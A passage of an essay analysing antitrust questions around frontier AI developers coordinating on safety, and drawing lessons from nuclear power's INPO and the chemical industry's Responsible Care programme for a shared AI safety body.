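OpenAI's Altman replied that the company welcomed federal safety requirements but could begin building public confidence without "an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Lehane was right about most work on tests and standards, but this only partly contradicts Amodei, who also wanted to coordinate the speed of development.

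Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In August, he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right about that, customers would have a lot to lose from a slowdown.

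The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, said existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also thought that genuine safety work needed no exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without one.

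The request also seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to let them slow development together. Such an exemption would address the legal problem that a waiver for conversations leaves open, but would be much easier to abuse.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself. The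 plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

The claim that the companies made an agreement looks fairly weak on these facts. Someone can agree with an essay without promising to follow it, and the law generally protects companies and their staff when they ask a government to act. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with evidence that the companies had privately agreed on limits or dates. They may also have trouble proving a loss. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another case, in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available.

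The suit against the AI companies may not end soon. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement, but even a weak suit can make a company's lawyers wary of further safety meetings.

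In his November essay, Amodei discussed legislation. His principles include a speed limit on development, according to thezvi. If Congress set the limit, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves, and they could lawfully lobby for it together.

### Whether common rules protect the largest developers

Ferguson's suspicion depends on there being both an exemption and regulation. If the leading companies merely agreed to slow down, a new company could overtake them, but this would be less likely if the law also made entry expensive. A requirement to spend $20 million a year on testing and audits would cost 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million.

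The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would favour Anthropic in this way, and suggests that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with common commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest too, but his point about who writes the rules does not depend on it.

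The usual reply is that the rules can be limited to the most capable models, as Hassabis and Anthropic propose in different ways. A company that makes a modest model for translating legal documents would then have no new costs. This answers much of the objection, but it gives less help to a company that is about to challenge the leaders, because its costs would start when its model became good enough to take their customers. Ferguson thinks the cost of building a competitive model is falling, so more small companies may reach that point.

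The safety body could reduce the burden on new developers by paying for their first tests from a common fund and charging members in proportion to their revenue. The tests would still have to be as strict for new developers as for established ones, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

A rule requiring a model's safeguards to survive determined attempts to remove them would be much harder for open-weight developers to meet, because anyone can download their models and alter them. The rule would exclude more open models than closed ones, and the closed developers who voted for it would profit, as the steel producers in *Allied Tube* profited from the vote against plastic pipes. It could still be justified for the most dangerous abilities, because open weights do make safeguards easier to remove. The body could defend the rule more easily in court if independent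 experts had written it, published their evidence and given open-weight developers a chance to show that a less restrictive rule would work.

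## What nuclear power and chemicals show about industry self-regulation

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Both disasters damaged the reputations of uninvolved companies, and each led an American industry to create its own safety programme. The nuclear programme had inspectors and a public regulator that could close a plant, while the chemical programme relied on companies to assess themselves for more than a decade. Economists have measured the chemical programme's results.

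### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit, in 1979. One of its jobs is to warn plants about problems at other plants. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island before a valve stuck open there in much the same way.

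INPO also inspects plants, and by 2011 it was visiting 66 sites, with 104 reactors and 26 operators, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, watch operators and maintenance crews at work, compare what they see with written objectives, and present their findings to the inspected utility's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and may return early if the rating is poor.

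The ratings are confidential, partly to encourage staff to speak openly, but the heads of other utilities see them. At an annual conference, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives can dismiss an inspector's criticism as fussy more easily than they can dismiss a place at the bottom of a list their peers have just seen.

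A poor rating can also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited has required plants to share their INPO reports as a condition of cover. The utilities own this mutual insurer, so careful utilities help pay for the accidents of careless ones. Federal law also requires the owners of every reactor in the country to contribute if an accident harms the public and the claims exceed the plant's own insurance. Their contributions are capped at more than $150 million per reactor.

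Behind INPO stands the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been criticising the plant for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

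In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and that its managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. A year later they rated the plant 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and management responded defensively. In October 1986 the inspectors found some improvement and improved the rating from 5 to 4.

The NRC had also noticed problems, and in June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors and criticised the operators' complacency, according to a later NRC document. Its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. But neither the NRC nor INPO seems to have known that operators were sleeping on duty.

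Six engineers from General Electric revealed it. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. They reported what they saw to management, and when that achieved nothing they went to the NRC. The NRC received the information on 24 March 1987 and a week later ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The plant's other reactor was already shut down for refuelling.

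In the company's own interviews, people then reported video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO had to press the company to let it read the interviews. INPO inspected the plant again in September 1987 and gave it another 5.

Pate concluded that senior management, which had blamed the operators, was at fault. In January 1988 he asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter contained no new substantive issues, but accepted that management was fully responsible. Austin and the chief executive left the company that year.

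The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, and smaller fines for 33 operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC let it restart only after its staff concluded that the company had dealt with the root causes (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had done its job, but he attached the warnings it had sent at the time, so his account of them is fairly reliable. The company had received the worst possible rating 15 months before the shutdown, and its chief executive had heard the criticism in person. The insurer was already receiving reports on the company's plants, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention it acting before the NRC intervened. INPO's private pressure seems to have worked only once the plant was closed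 and the company needed permission to reopen it.

The engineers' role is relevant to AI developers that are admitting outside evaluators. Pate thought the operators resented the engineers and probably behaved worse because of them. He also advised the company to cut back on oversight from outside the normal chain of command, because such oversight would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. This is a reasonable concern, but the sleeping might have gone on for much longer without the engineers, who were also free to go to the NRC. An evaluator embedded at an AI company needs the same freedom, and an agency to go to that can act within a week.

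### How much credit INPO deserves

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Rees describes INPO as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. In 2011, the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion suggested that oil companies create a similar institute to supplement government oversight. The commission wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

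American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because they broke down less often and spent less time closed for maintenance. But every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers cannot measure INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time.

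Regulation and ownership also changed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training and better control rooms and expanded its use of inspectors who work at the plants full-time. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold nearly half of the country's reactors to companies that specialised in running them. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates these market changes with a 10% increase in output. INPO had existed for two decades by then, so it was not solely responsible for the later improvement.

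INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years the corrosion was developing, but having two inspectors didn't help because both missed it.

### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

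The trade association for American chemical companies, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989. The share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and people who did not live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies.

Every member of the association had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the first decade it never did, and one board member described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

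In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law had required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox weighted these emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

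Large companies, well-known ones and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because a bad reputation for the industry would hurt them most. But companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to belong. A polluter has good reason to join if membership makes it look responsible and nobody checks whether it is. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and argued that a real threat of expulsion helps to keep such companies out.

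### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association that looked only at its members could have reported impressive progress.

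King and Lenox found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members when they compared each company with itself over time. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, but it relies on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

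Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow may then find it cheaper to join Responsible Care, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect what its plant in Louisiana emits. They used circumstances like these at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, then estimated how membership changed pollution at each plant. The method would mislead if companies passed cleaner technology from one plant to another.

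Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, about as much as the average plant cut in four years. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft that used fewer plants, they found no difference in most of their calculations and an increase of 7–9% in some. But neither version suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

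The same economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The two estimates differ widely, but both suggest that members had fewer accidents. Even the smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

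A company may have followed the safety codes more carefully because accidents are expensive and hard to hide. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explains that American rules at the time required a report when an accident killed a worker or put three in hospital. An explosion can also destroy the plant, while extra pollution costs the plant's owner little unless someone notices. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary body may help them prevent agents from attacking well-known websites but do much less about careless security or rushed testing that nobody outside the company can see.

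Responsible Care also seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies in the industry. The harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began. Investors may have been right to feel reassured about accidents, but the companies had not earned the trust they gained on pollution.

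### What compulsory certification changed

According to King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the chemical association resisted the early research. It then changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor.

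This let researchers test whether outside checks were what had been missing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, it found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

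Both studies might have missed a small benefit, particularly the one on accidents, because accidents are rare. King was more hopeful in his article, citing research that found members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research was published in 2005, too early to measure the effect of compulsory certification.

The auditors mainly checked whether a company had a suitable management system, and a company could have one while setting itself easy targets. This may explain the disappointing results. The audits under the White House accord could have the same weakness if developers write their own internal standards. ISO 14001 certification did seem to help factories obey government limits, rather than targets they had set themselves.

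The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a figure for non-members, who may have cut theirs by more, the 6% cut is weak evidence that the Responsible Care programme reduces pollution.

### How frontier AI compares

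The nuclear programme probably worked better than the chemical one, though the evidence for it is weaker. The table compares their conditions with those in AI in early December 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals, before compulsory certification | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 operators in 2011, all of them members | About 180 members, with most companies outside | About five leading developers, not all willing to join |
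| Shared fate | Every owner helps to pay for a major accident | A shared reputation | A partly shared reputation |
| Measurable performance | Output, shutdowns and workers' radiation doses | Public figures on toxic emissions from each plant | Few comparable figures on safety |
| Outside pressure | A regulator that can close a plant | Government pollution rules, but no regulator enforcing the codes | Strongest in the European Union |
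| Sanctions | Peer pressure, insurance and referral to the regulator | No expulsions | None announced for the planned authority |
| Competition between members | Little until the late 1990s | Considerable | Intense |

Of the conditions that favour self-regulation, AI best meets the need for a small number of companies. Five chief executives can easily meet and keep track of what each other's companies are doing. But the nuclear industry's membership was also stable, because a newcomer needed a licence and many years to build a reactor. An AI company can join the leaders within a couple of years, as xAI did, so a body that covers every frontier developer today may not do so for long.

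Frontier developers are less exposed to one another's accidents than nuclear utilities are. The attack on Hugging Face caused trouble for OpenAI's rivals, including new demands for regulation, but a rival could also gain the customers that OpenAI lost. A utility in Ohio gained almost nothing when a reactor in Pennsylvania closed. Researchers could measure the net effect with Barnett and King's approach, by tracking the share prices of listed developers such as Google and Anthropic after an accident at another company.

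The developers could also choose to share the cost of one another's disasters by setting up a mutual insurer. If each of five members agreed to pay up to $1 billion towards a disaster that another member caused, each would have a strong reason to support strict inspections of the other four. Without those inspections, the insurer could encourage carelessness, because a company's rivals would pay part of the cost of any disaster it caused.

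Performance is much harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's disappointing results only because the law required every chemical plant, member or not, to report its emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. For AI, a legislature could require all frontier developers to report the same kinds of incident in the same way, whether or not they belong to a shared safety body. Auditors would also have to check how well each company's monitoring works, because incident counts would mean little if companies missed many incidents.

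American developers face no regulator like the NRC. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June showed that the government can make a company withdraw a model quickly, but the order relied on a power designed for something else. The European Commission can order a model off its market under the AI Act, and American states can sue. A shared safety body could make better use of these authorities than INPO made of the NRC at Peach Bottom. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had voluntarily shown the NRC its assessments only twice. The AI body's contract could instead require it to report to the authorities any developer that received the worst rating or failed to fix a serious problem by the deadline. Executives might then speak less openly to inspectors, but would find them much harder to ignore.

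Responsible Care had no sanctions, so members benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not they followed its codes. Membership benefits therefore did nothing to deter breaches. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start with the same problem if it could not suspend a member's certificate.

Competition is probably the biggest difference between AI and nuclear power. For most of INPO's first two decades, a typical utility was the only supplier in its area, and state regulators set prices that let it recover its reasonable costs. It lost money when it closed a reactor for repairs, but it did not lose customers to another utility. Utilities could therefore lend inspectors to one another and share lessons with little risk of helping a competitor.

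*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved at reactors after utilities sold them to companies that competed on price. However, INPO and the NRC were already overseeing the new owners, who also had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns because a reactor earns money only while it is running. By contrast, an AI developer can often earn more by releasing a model before it has finished testing it.

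Oil companies resemble AI developers more closely in this respect. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that an oil industry version of INPO would raise antitrust concerns and might expose companies' proprietary information. The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, which makes it easier for inspectors to criticise a member without worrying about the effect on the industry's lobbying. A shared safety body for AI could be kept separate from lobbying in the same way.

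A common body for AI developers could not safely copy the nuclear industry's use of inspectors on loan from other companies. Even an honest engineer from Google would learn a great deal from a week inside Anthropic, so the body would need its own permanent inspectors. It could still show the chief executives a ranking of their companies' safety if it left out anything that revealed a rival's plans.
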